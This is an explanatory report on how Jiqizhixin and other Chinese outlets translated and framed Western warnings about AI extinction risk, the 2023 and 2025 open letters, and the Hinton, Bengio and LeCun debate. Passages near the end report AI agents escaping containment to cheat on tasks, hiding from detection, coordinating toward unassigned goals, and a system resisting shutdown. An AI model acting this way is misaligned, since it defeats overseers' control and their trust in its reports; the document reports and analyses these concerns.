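# How Jiqizhixin has reported warnings and open letters about AI extinction risk since 2023

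## What Jiqizhixin is and how it makes its articles

Jiqizhixin (机器之心, literally "mind of the machine") is a Chinese media outlet devoted to artificial intelligence. It publishes in Chinese on its website and on the messaging app WeChat, and in English under the name Synced. It writes mainly for people who build or study AI systems.

Since 2023, people in the field Jiqizhixin covers have argued about whether AI could wipe out humanity. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind modern neural networks, have warned that it could. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, thinks the fear is misplaced. Many people signed two texts on the subject in 2023. The pause letter called for a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the extinction statement, a single sentence, ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Most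 of this debate was in English, so Chinese readers often read it in translation.

Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. The term excludes job losses, biased software and even a disaster that kills millions, though a news article can easily group them all under the word "risk". The Chinese phrase is 灭绝风险 (*mièjué fēngxiǎn*). *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a survey from Peking University, uses this phrase when quoting the extinction statement.

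### History, owners and readers

Sources disagree on whether Jiqizhixin was founded in 2014 or 2015. The company's own description in Wizikey's *Synced*, a media directory entry, gives March 2014. ChinaTalk's *The WeChat AI Field Guide*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, gives 2015, as does AI Ecosystem's *Jiqi Zhixin Companies*, a short company profile. When Jiqizhixin (2017) opened its glossary of AI terms to the public that July, the editors mentioned more than two years' experience of translating foreign material, which fits either date. None of these sources gives a founder's name with the date.

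Jiqi Zhixin Technology, a Beijing company, operates Jiqizhixin. The latest available ownership details are from August 2017, when 4Paradigm, a Beijing firm that applies machine learning in finance and telecommunications, reportedly bought a stake. Marbridge Consulting's *AI and Tech News Platform 'Synced' Completes RMB 7-digit Funding* (2017) reported the purchase, in a round of at least one million yuan and less than ten million. Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, had led an earlier round, which Marbridge covered that February. The 2017 article does not give the size of either stake, and the shareholders may have changed considerably in the nine years since.

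At least one AI company, then, owned part of a publication that reports on AI companies. The outlet also sold services to the industry. Marbridge Consulting listed investment matching, recruitment and help with international partnerships. LaunchVic's company database entry, *jiqi zhixin*, adds subscriptions, partnerships and sponsored content as sources of income, though such entries tend to repeat what companies supply. A firmer example is the English edition's China news page, which carried Synced's *Chinese AI Startup Brings Diabetes Prediction to Shanghai Hospital* along with a notice that Synced was organising a conference in Stockholm for Tencent, the owner of WeChat. These ties give the outlet a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the industry, but they are not evidence that an investor or client ever shaped an article. Judging whether they affected its treatment of extinction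 risk requires reading the articles themselves.

The audience figures are old. On Wizikey, Jiqizhixin claims to have had over 140,000 WeChat subscribers in spring 2016. AI Ecosystem gives an undated figure of 500,000 users across several platforms. The two figures can't be used to measure growth, because someone who follows the outlet on several platforms may be counted more than once. Neither figure measures how many people read any particular article in 2023 or later. The newsletter ChinaTalk is probably a better guide to the outlet's standing. ChinaTalk calls Jiqizhixin a leading source on emerging technology in China and notes that it follows machine learning research much more closely than general technology publications do.

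One of Jiqizhixin's channels is WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. Newspapers, ministries and companies can open "official accounts" there and send articles to their subscribers' feeds, much like an email newsletter. Readers pass these articles on to friends and groups. A headline often has to attract readers from within a crowded list.

The English edition, Synced (syncedreview.com), has a different readership, so an article there does not establish that Chinese subscribers saw the same story or saw it told the same way. Synced was covering Hinton, LeCun and Bengio well before the warnings of 2023. Its 2020 report on a New York conference where the three shared a stage had a headline suggesting that they might have different approaches to deep learning.

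### How a foreign source becomes a Chinese article

Chinese journalists use the word 编译 (*biānyì*), which combines "edit" and "translate". In this report, a "compiled article" is a Chinese text that editors produce mainly by translating and condensing foreign sources. It may follow one source closely or combine several.

Jiqizhixin said in 2017 that the foreign material consists of technical blogs, research papers and the views of experts. The editors did not explain how they choose among these, but they explained at some length how they translate.

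One of their own examples of the difficulty comes from a paper by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on the "differentiable boundary tree", a way of classifying data by comparing it with stored examples arranged in a tree. Jiqizhixin's translators wrote 可微分界树. Readers objected that this was hard to understand without the English beside it, and proposed adding one character, 边, to make 可微分边界树. In the translators' version, 分 can belong to either the word before it ("differentiable") or the word after it ("boundary"), and the added character removes the ambiguity. The editors published the objection themselves and offered the glossary partly as a remedy for such cases.

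The glossary's rules for common terms put correctness first and familiarity second, and the translators normally drop the English. "Logistic regression", a standard statistical method, was difficult because its familiar Chinese name suggests a connection with logic, while readers would not recognise the more exact "log-odds regression". The translators left "logistic" untranslated. For rare terms they consider only accuracy and usually keep the English in the text. When an English word has several meanings, they choose the translation by context. For example, "bias" gets one Chinese word when it means an adjustable number inside a neural network and another when it means a kind of error.

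The editors admitted that they still made mistakes, especially with rare and ambiguous terms. For example, the first edition of the glossary lists an "Addictive model", evidently a typo for "additive model", and the Chinese beside it means "additive learning".

Jiqizhixin's *Artificial-Intelligence-Terminology-Database*, a later version of the same glossary, had grown from 500 terms to 2,442 by February 2022. By then outside specialists, including the machine learning professor Zhou Zhihua, had helped settle disputed translations. For "dropout", a training technique that temporarily removes parts of a network, they agreed on a Chinese name meaning roughly "temporary withdrawal method", because the original paper describes "temporarily removing" units.

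But the effort went into technical vocabulary. The 2017 list of 500 terms includes artificial general intelligence but not alignment, superintelligence or extinction. The rules also give no guidance on words such as "could", "might" and "unless", which warnings depend on, so a translator who is careful with technical terms may still turn a possibility into a prediction.

The headline of Jiqizhixin's *AI开始「研究自己」* (2026) has two halves. The first means "AI begins to 'study itself'". The second is more sober and describes something called Mechanist as opening up a science of the mechanisms of machine intelligence. The article opens with a paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* about "knowledge editing", which means changing particular things a language model has learned without retraining it from scratch. A reader drawn in on WeChat by the first half of the headline therefore begins with a fairly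 narrow method.

Editors can also add material. In the glossary, they attached earlier Jiqizhixin articles to individual terms, including three to the entry for "algorithm". In a news article, they might add an introductory note, a paragraph of background or a judgement at the end. If the addition isn't labelled, a reader would need the foreign original to tell whether an opinion came from it or from the editors.

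Jiqizhixin then publishes the article on WeChat, and other sites copy it. Sina, a large Chinese web portal, ran the piece on Mechanist on 5 September 2026, naming "机器之心Pro" as the source and linking to the WeChat original. Copies can appear years later. Alibaba Cloud's developer site has a repost of Jiqizhixin's 2017 glossary announcement, and an image in it has a file name dated 29 November 2021, so the copy probably appeared more than four years after the original.

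### Where the message can change

A short Chinese version of a business report differs from the original in several kinds of ways. ReWork, a company that organises AI conferences, published the original, a white paper on the use of AI in business. AI Era (新智元), one of Jiqizhixin's main competitors, turned it into a Chinese article, which HRTechChina, a site on personnel technology, reposted as *未来5年AI应用报告* ("Report on AI applications in the next five years"). An editor's note at the top names both AI Era and ReWork, which makes the article's sources unusually easy to trace.

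The white paper's file name contains the question "Should You Be Using AI In Your Business", while the Chinese headline has no question and advertises a five-year outlook with advice from scientists at Google, DeepMind and Nvidia. However, the boldest forecast in the introduction is that models will grow exponentially over the coming decades and reach or even surpass human level. A reader who remembers only the headline may well think this forecast is for the next five years.

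The introduction attributes that forecast to "the interviewees" as a group. The Chinese wording doesn't make clear whether they all held it or only one did, perhaps with conditions that the summary left out. At some stage, someone also misspelled the name of the DeepMind researcher Jörg Bornschein as "Bornschien", a trivial error of the kind that later copies preserve.

Editing and translation can distort a warning about extinction more easily than a business report, because more of the warning's meaning depends on its qualifications. Suppose a researcher tells a newspaper that AI might escape human control if companies keep neglecting safety work. The newspaper leaves out the condition, a Chinese editor translates what remains, and a headline writer replaces "might" with "will". Each change is small, but together they turn a conditional warning into a firm prediction. The quotation marks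 may remain even though the wording has changed, so if someone translates the Chinese back into English, the researcher may appear to have said a sentence that they never spoke.

A cautious editor may instead soften a warning, or surround it with so many reassuring comments that it loses its force. Confirming such changes requires comparing the Chinese article with the foreign source the editors actually used, which may be a news report rather than the letter or interview itself. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether Jiqizhixin or the foreign newsroom left something out.

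### Competitors, reposts and the rule for crediting an article

Jiqizhixin competes with two outlets that cover similar topics, QbitAI (量子位) and AI Era. ChinaTalk describes the coverage of QbitAI, an AI media startup, as relatively accessible and interested in popular trends. According to the same guide, AI Era mixes explanations of new research with repackaged stories from Western technology media, and does little original reporting. All three publish through WeChat. When OpenAI releases a model or a famous researcher gives an interview, a Chinese reader may find an article about it from each outlet, and once other sites have copied the articles, it is easy to lose track of which outlet wrote which.

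AI Era's (新智元) *OpenAI公开62页核心手稿！AI连破十大「菲尔兹奖级」难题* (August 2026) covers a 62-page manuscript in which OpenAI set out its model's work on ten mathematical problems "of Fields Medal level". Sina lists the author as an account called "Rolling News" (滚动消息), while AI Era's name appears in brackets at the start of the text. A reader who relied on the author line would credit the wrong publisher, and one who relied on the subject could just as easily guess Jiqizhixin.

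Worse, some sites remove Jiqizhixin's name. On 17golang, a site for programmers, a copied introduction describes AIxiv, a column for academic work, as belonging to "this site" (本站). But the submission addresses end in jiqizhixin.com, and one begins with "liyazhou", which matches Li Yazhou (李亚洲), whom Jiqizhixin lists among the staff behind its glossary. The column almost certainly came from Jiqizhixin, and a person or program almost certainly replaced the outlet's name with "this site". Copies altered in this way may contain other changes.

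For these reasons, an article counts here as Jiqizhixin's only if it appears on the outlet's own website or WeChat account, on Synced, its English edition, or in a repost that names Jiqizhixin as the source. A similar style, a shared subject or an e-mail address in the text is not enough. This rule will exclude some genuine articles, including the copies on 17golang, but that seems acceptable because attributing AI Era's articles to Jiqizhixin is the more likely mistake.

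A repost that passes the test is still weaker evidence than the original. It shows who published the article, but the reposting site may have changed the headline or cut a paragraph. When the exact wording matters, such as the choice between "might" and "will", the WeChat text takes priority.

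## How it reported the open letters and their Chinese signatories

No Jiqizhixin article has been found, in a form that meets the crediting rule, about the pause letter, the extinction statement, the superintelligence statement or the text that Chinese and Western scientists issued in October 2023. The outlet may well have covered all four, but it is unknown how it translated them, whether it noticed the false signatures on the pause letter, or what it told readers about the Chinese signatories. The texts are public, as are several other Chinese articles about them, and these show what would need checking in a Jiqizhixin version.

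### The pause letter

The letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, was dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules during the pause. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content and liability for harm caused by AI.

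"Pause Giant AI Experiments" did not call for a halt to AI development in general, only a step back from the race towards ever larger and less predictable models. The word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the letter. The closest passages are questions about whether people should build nonhuman minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. These come directly after questions about propaganda and lost jobs. A Chinese editor could therefore summarise the letter fairly accurately without mentioning extinction risk.

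Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio were among the early signatories. The list had 1,125 names at an early count and more than 30,000 by February 2026, but some of the early names were false. Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Bill Gates were at the top of the list before the press embargo ended, which made it look as if Altman was asking his own company to stop work on its next model. The rapper Ja Rule was also listed. When Gorrell asked about the names, the institute replied that it had tightened its vetting.

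Two other false names, Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, mattered more for coverage in China. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, a South Korean report that draws on The Guardian, identified both as false. LeCun publicly opposed the letter. By 1 April, the list had about 1,800 names. The same report also mentions that researchers whose papers the letter cited as evidence of danger thought it overstated the case.

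An editor could have copied a false name in good faith on the first day, but would have had much less excuse for repeating it in mid-April. We can therefore conclude little from a first-day article that omits the problem, unless it was later corrected or a later article repeated the mistake.

Two Chinese articles about the letter survive in part on Redian News, a site that reposts articles from elsewhere. The headline of *马斯克签署千人联名信* means "Musk signs thousand-name joint letter: GPT-4 is too dangerous, all AI labs must immediately pause research!" This is wrong, because the signatories did not ask anyone to withdraw GPT-4 or stop working with it, and they wanted to pause one kind of training, not all research. The headline of *别让GPT-4再进化!马斯克带头签署千人联名信,紧急呼吁AI实验室立即暂停研究* begins "Don't let GPT-4 evolve any further!", which is closer to the request, but it also describes a pause in "research".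 Both headlines name Musk, but neither mentions that the proposed pause was for six months.

It is unclear who wrote the two articles that Redian News reposted. Redian News gives the source of both as "qq", which could mean Jiqizhixin, QbitAI, AI Era or any other WeChat account, since WeChat articles have addresses under Tencent's domain qq.com. The second repost ends with the headlines of two more articles, one about WeChat's new palm-payment feature and the other about a fake AI image of a fashionably dressed Pope. If these came from the same account, it was probably a general technology account, but Redian News may have added the headlines itself.

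An unsigned Chinese article about the extinction statement, posted on a programmers' blogging site, includes a full translation of the pause letter. Four of its questions and all six of its policy demands match the surviving text of the "GPT-4 is too dangerous" article word for word. Two translators are unlikely to have chosen the same wording throughout, so one article probably copied the other, or both copied a third. Both reduce the four verbs "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace" to two, meaning "surpass" and "replace", but keep "might" as 可能. The body of the "GPT-4 is too dangerous" article was therefore more careful than its headline. The match does not identify the translator, and neither article counts as Jiqizhixin's.

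For comparison, *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity* (Gong, 2023), an opinion piece on an English-language page of the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, quoted the letter's request with both its limits, the six months and the GPT-4 threshold. Its headline also kept a "could". The letter describes laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race", but Gong paraphrased this as laboratories that "are out-of-control in their race". This small and probably accidental error moves the blame from the competition to the companies.

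### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk* two months later, on 30 May 2023. The signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war, but did not call for a pause, a regulator or any other policy. According to its introduction, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted to make it widely known how many experts shared that concern. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

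The organisers were the first to exaggerate the statement, in the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signed statement is about priorities, and someone could accept it while thinking that nuclear war is far more likely. If a Chinese article described AI as equally dangerous, its editors may have taken the comparison from the press release.

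The unsigned Chinese article does make that comparison, calling for AI to be treated as a risk equal to pandemics and nuclear war. But it also makes a worse error in translating the statement's only sentence. It renders the key phrase as 降低人工智能灭绝的风险, which most naturally means "reduce the risk of artificial intelligence going extinct". A few paragraphs later the writer correctly refers to a risk of *human* extinction, so an attentive reader would work out the meaning.

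Because the statement was only one sentence long, the unsigned article had room for other material. It included fears about jobs, Altman's proposal for an international agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy, and the full pause letter, still with the old count of 1,125 signatures. This gave readers useful background, but it also surrounded a statement about extinction with a good deal of material on other subjects.

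Three signatories worked at Chinese institutions. TechNode, which covers Chinese technology in English, named them in *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk, backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) as Ya-Qin Zhang (张亚勤) and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi (曾毅) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. It added that Zeng had co-written a 2020 article on obstacles to cross-cultural cooperation in AI ethics.

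Zhang, Zeng and Zhan were three of more than 370 signatories, less than one per cent, so the headline gave them far more prominence than their share of the list. But they were easy to find in an early copy of the list, where Zhang is seventh, two places below Anthropic's chief executive, and Zeng and Zhan are twelfth and thirteenth. The Chinese article, which has no byline, reproduces that list in English at the end, but its Chinese text singles out Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Hinton and Bengio. Readers who skipped the English would not have learned that anyone in China had signed.

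So it matters where an article puts the names, as well as whether it includes them. They may be in the headline, in the Chinese text or only in an appendix. An interview with one of the three would be a much larger editorial commitment than naming them in any of these places.

### Chinese scientists and the later statements

Chinese scientists played a much larger part in the October 2023 statement. Its signatories included several Chinese academics who were about to attend the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, among them Andrew Yao (姚期智), a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua. They warned that advanced AI would pose an "existential risk to humanity" in the coming decades. They called for an international regulator, compulsory registration and auditing of advanced systems, and immediate shutdown procedures. They also wanted developers to spend 30 per cent of their research budgets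 on safety.

This text combines an explicit warning about humanity's survival with a list of policies, which the earlier two had kept separate. An editor could lead with either. A headline about registration and audits would make it a story about regulation, and the warning might then appear only late in the article or not at all.

The statement came out of a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists Yao as a signatory of the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice. Bengio also signed the Oxford statement, while Hinton is listed only for Beijing and Venice. Yao had been signing these statements for two years when he signed the superintelligence statement in 2025, so that signature was not a sudden change of mind.

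The superintelligence statement, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, goes further than the pause letter. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that could outthink people at nearly every cognitive task. The ban would have no fixed end date and would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. A headline that announces a call to "ban AI" omits both conditions and the fact that the ban would apply only to superintelligence.

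Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* counted more than 800 signatories on the first day, including Yao and Zhang. Zhang had now endorsed both the mild sentence of 2023 and the much more demanding text of 2025. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak also signed, as did Susan Rice, national security adviser to President Obama. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatures and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, including religious leaders and five Nobel laureates. By February 2026 the total had passed 130,000. Most signatories are not AI experts, so the total is better evidence of public support than of scientific agreement, and the statement makes the ban depend on both.

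Such a mixed list of signatories gives editors an easy story about unlikely allies, and the South Korean headline is an example. Editors can also leave out extinction more easily than in 2023. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that the statement puts extinction at the end of a list of dangers that includes economic upheaval, loss of human control and threats to civil liberties. The organisers' website has a Chinese version of the statement, so anyone checking a Chinese article can compare the wording.

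The Decoder also pointed out that the pause letter had not slowed the industry. The appeals have continued, and some now come from inside the companies. In July 2026 more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked Washington for help building a plan to slow AI down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Yao and the other scientists of October 2023 had instead wanted an international regulator.

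## How it reported Hinton's and Bengio's warnings and the sceptics

Hinton and Bengio also explained their fears in interviews and blog posts in 2023, and LeCun and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, argued against them. No Jiqizhixin article on these arguments has turned up, so it is unclear whether the outlet took a side or treated them as a quarrel between famous scientists. Articles about the same people in other Chinese-language outlets show what Chinese versions of the arguments tend to keep and leave out.

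### Hinton's departure from Google

On 1 May 2023, The New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google. The same day, Hinton complained on Twitter that the reporter, Cade Metz, had implied he left to criticise the company. He wrote that he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", which had "acted very responsibly". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported the denial the next day, so an editor compiling an article after that should have seen it.

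Hinton understood Metz's account to mean that he had left to expose his employer. By his own account, he was worried about the technology, whoever built it. According to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton, then 75, also gave as reasons his age and a change of mind about the relationship between humans and digital intelligence.

The Taiwanese site TechNews only partly passed the test. Its Chinese quotation begins at "I left" and omits the sentence about Metz, although the full English tweet appears underneath. Someone who reads only the Chinese learns Hinton's motive but not that he was correcting a newspaper. TechNews was more careful about extinction. Before he left Google, Hinton was asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity and said that it was not inconceivable, and the Chinese keeps that double negative.

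### Bengio on rogue AI

Later that month, Bengio published the blog post "How Rogue AIs may Arise". Quoting the post in a video script, jai gives its definition of a rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of" humanity. This covers more than extinction, so a Chinese article that called all such harm 灭绝 ("extinction") would overstate it.

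Bengio's warning was also about the future. Business Insider reported in the autumn that he did not think existing systems were anywhere close to posing an existential risk, but thought things could become "catastrophic" later. According to The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is*, he saw two main routes to disaster. People might misuse very powerful systems, or a system with the goal of preserving itself might come to threaten human existence as it outperformed people.

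### LeCun and Ng against the pause

In April 2023, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Ng held their online conversation, "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea". It drew thousands of viewers, according to VentureBeat's *Titans of AI industry Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun oppose call for pause on powerful AI systems*.

Neither Ng nor LeCun thought AI was harmless. In the transcript *Ng and LeCun on the 6 Month Pause*, Ng distinguished real worries, such as bias and economic displacement, from speculative ones about artificial general intelligence and "evil sentient killer robots". He also called Bengio, who had signed the letter, a friend. A week later, he wrote more bluntly in *Time to push back on AI pessimism* that "AI doomsayers" had stoked widespread fear with unlikely scenarios such as losing control of a runaway AI, while most of the field was building things that help people. Accurate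 coverage of Ng would include both his concern about AI's harms and his view that a loss of control was unlikely.

LeCun signed neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement. His name appeared falsely on the first, and Quartz listed him as a signatory of the second, so an editor relying on English sources could have wrongly reported that he signed either one. Mindplex's *Should we pause development of AI systems smarter than GPT-4* listed him among those who refused to sign the pause letter and quoted his joke about it, in which the Catholic Church of 1440 calls for a six-month moratorium on the printing press. It also listed Sam Altman, who signed the extinction statement two months later, so someone's position on one text doesn't reliably show their position on the other.

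LeCun objected to much more than the six-month pause. According to Digital Trends, he told the BBC in Paris that the idea of an existential threat was "preposterously ridiculous" and that fears of a takeover were "a projection of human nature on machines". His argument is that people want to dominate one another and wrongly assume a machine would too. This works well against stories about ambitious robots but is weaker against Bengio. A system with no desire to rule could still resist being switched off, because it can't finish its task once it is off.

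### The Beijing conference

In June 2023, LeCun spoke by video at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. PingWest, a Chinese technology outlet, published a summary of the talk that it said ChatGPT had written, followed by a rough English transcript made from live captions.

The summary gives LeCun's technical argument that supervised learning needs too many labelled examples and reinforcement learning too many trials. He said self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, had been a great success, but the resulting systems were brittle and made stupid mistakes. They reacted quickly but did not really reason or plan, because they performed a roughly fixed number of computing steps between input and output. He expected researchers to work on these problems over the following decade or so.

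The ChatGPT summary ends with the importance of reasoning and planning. The talk was largely about research directions, and readers could miss that it also helps explain LeCun's doubts about extinction, because if machines can't plan, a machine that outmanoeuvres humanity is a long way off.

That part of the case is weaker now than it was in 2023. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes AI agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them. Bengio thinks recent incidents show that AI can already plan over days or weeks. An editor who repeated LeCun's 2023 description today without its date would mislead readers about current systems. The incidents don't settle LeCun's separate point about projecting human nature onto machines.

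### The autumn dispute

In October 2023, LeCun posted on Facebook asking experts who did not believe in extinction threats to speak up, and Bengio argued with him in the comments. Within weeks, Hinton, Ng, LeCun and Bengio were answering one another in public. VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* contrasted this with the optimism they had shared for years.

Ng accused big technology companies of inflating the danger to squash competition from open-source developers. Business Insider reported that Hinton summarised this as a claim that extinction risk was "a big-tech conspiracy", and offered himself as a counterexample because he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. That is a fair answer about Hinton's own motives, but it doesn't show that companies have no interest in exaggerating. Ng's accusation, even if true, doesn't show that the danger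 is small.

Bengio's reply to LeCun was more substantive. Bengio said LeCun had agreed that machines might plausibly reach human-level ability within a few years to a few decades, so they disagreed less about timing than about what to do in the meantime. Bengio thought the uncertainty and the stakes were too great to dismiss the risk.

Hinton made a different argument, about expert opinion. He said that by calling the risk of a takeover minuscule, LeCun was giving a great deal of weight to his own view and hardly any to the views of equally qualified people. LeCun answered that those people's assumptions were wrong. Benzinga's *AI godfathers quarrel over the risk of AI taking over humanity again* reported the exchange along with an earlier jibe of Hinton's, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer". The jibe is easier to translate and makes a better headline, but a reader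 who saw only the jibe would not learn why the two disagree.

### Hinton and Bengio in Chinese media in 2026

By 2026, much of the coverage of Hinton focused on how likely he thought human extinction was. On 10 September the BBC asked him whether the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was greater than 10 per cent. Hinton replied that 10 per cent was not "unreasonable", and that the risk was very hard to estimate because humans had never created anything that might be cleverer than themselves. Dong Jing's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (2026) ("Will AI really destroy humanity?"), on the Chinese financial site Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), reports this accurately in the body, but the summary at the top says he believes the probability exceeds 10 per cent. The site also uses that summary as the text for shared links, so people who were sent the article would have seen the wrong version first.

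The summary also states Bengio's position more strongly than the body does. It describes existing alignment measures as possibly 形同虚设, roughly "existing in name only". In the body, Bengio makes the narrower point that companies may be hiding the problem by rewarding AIs that cheat without getting caught, and he says researchers should keep working on ways to monitor what systems do and think.

Dong gave the warnings most of the space and did not mention LeCun. Dong ended with Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, who blamed the summer's incidents on weak security around the systems rather than any drive towards autonomy within them.

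Five weeks later, another Chinese outlet, Zimubang (字母榜), published *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), which set Hinton against Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. The headline means "Hinton hits back at Jensen Huang: the probability of AI wiping out humanity is 10% to 20%". The article gives the period as the next few decades, much longer than the BBC's ten years. It also says that Hinton gave a figure of about 10 per cent in 2023 and later raised it, but it describes the earlier figure as the probability of "catastrophic" consequences, which need not mean extinction.

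Zimubang quoted Huang's complaint that the number was based on neither science nor research, followed by Hinton's reply that he was not predicting anything. Hinton compared the figure to a warning that a car has a 10 per cent chance of rolling over, which is enough to stop anyone getting in. So Hinton partly concedes Huang's point about the number, but they disagree about whether a rough figure is a reasonable way to tell people that a danger is serious. The headline obscures this by presenting the figure as a measurement.

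In June, QbitAI's *Hinton吹哨了* (听雨, 2026) presented Hinton's belief that AI is already conscious as "whistle-blowing" in its headline. Yet in the translated interview, Hinton explains that he seldom talks about this belief because it makes people resistant to the rest of what he has to say about safety. The body of the article includes that remark and also notes a change in Hinton's thinking, from how to restrain AI to why a superintelligence would treat people well.

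### What a study of Chinese media found

These few articles come from different outlets, so they can't show how Chinese coverage as a whole has changed. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) uses a larger sample of 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays about advanced AI. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, collected the sources during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

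| Essay | Main subject | Chinese sources |
|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | Keeping the United States ahead | 13 |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | States deterring one another from building superintelligence | 6 |
| "AI 2027" | A race between the United States and China | More than 20 |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" | The risks of powerful AI and defences against them | More than 20 |

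Duff classed 85 per cent of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay. He also describes the general pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement", which is more generous than the figure alone supports. A writer can translate a warning faithfully without agreeing with it, and a neutral article can still contain mistakes.

The Chinese writers most often left out the essays' discussion of China. Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, though it is a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60 per cent for "AI 2027" and 18 per cent for "The Adolescence of Technology", by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Wall Street News translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. AI Era cut everything about China from its timeline of "AI 2027".

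Duff thinks individual writers and editors probably made these cuts without state instruction, partly because readers are more interested in technology than in geopolitics. If he is right, they should be less likely to cut a warning about AI escaping human control than one about the Chinese government. But none of the four essays is by Hinton or Bengio, so the study doesn't test this on their warnings.

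Duff names Jiqizhixin, under its English name Synced, and AI Era as examples of the highest-quality sources, and says each has millions of followers. This implies that Jiqizhixin was in his sample, but he gives no separate figures for it and quotes none of its articles. He suggests that people who write for the two outlets may influence policymakers and staff at Chinese AI companies, for instance by making them aware that advanced AI could be hard to control. His examples of cutting out China include one from AI Era but none from Jiqizhixin.
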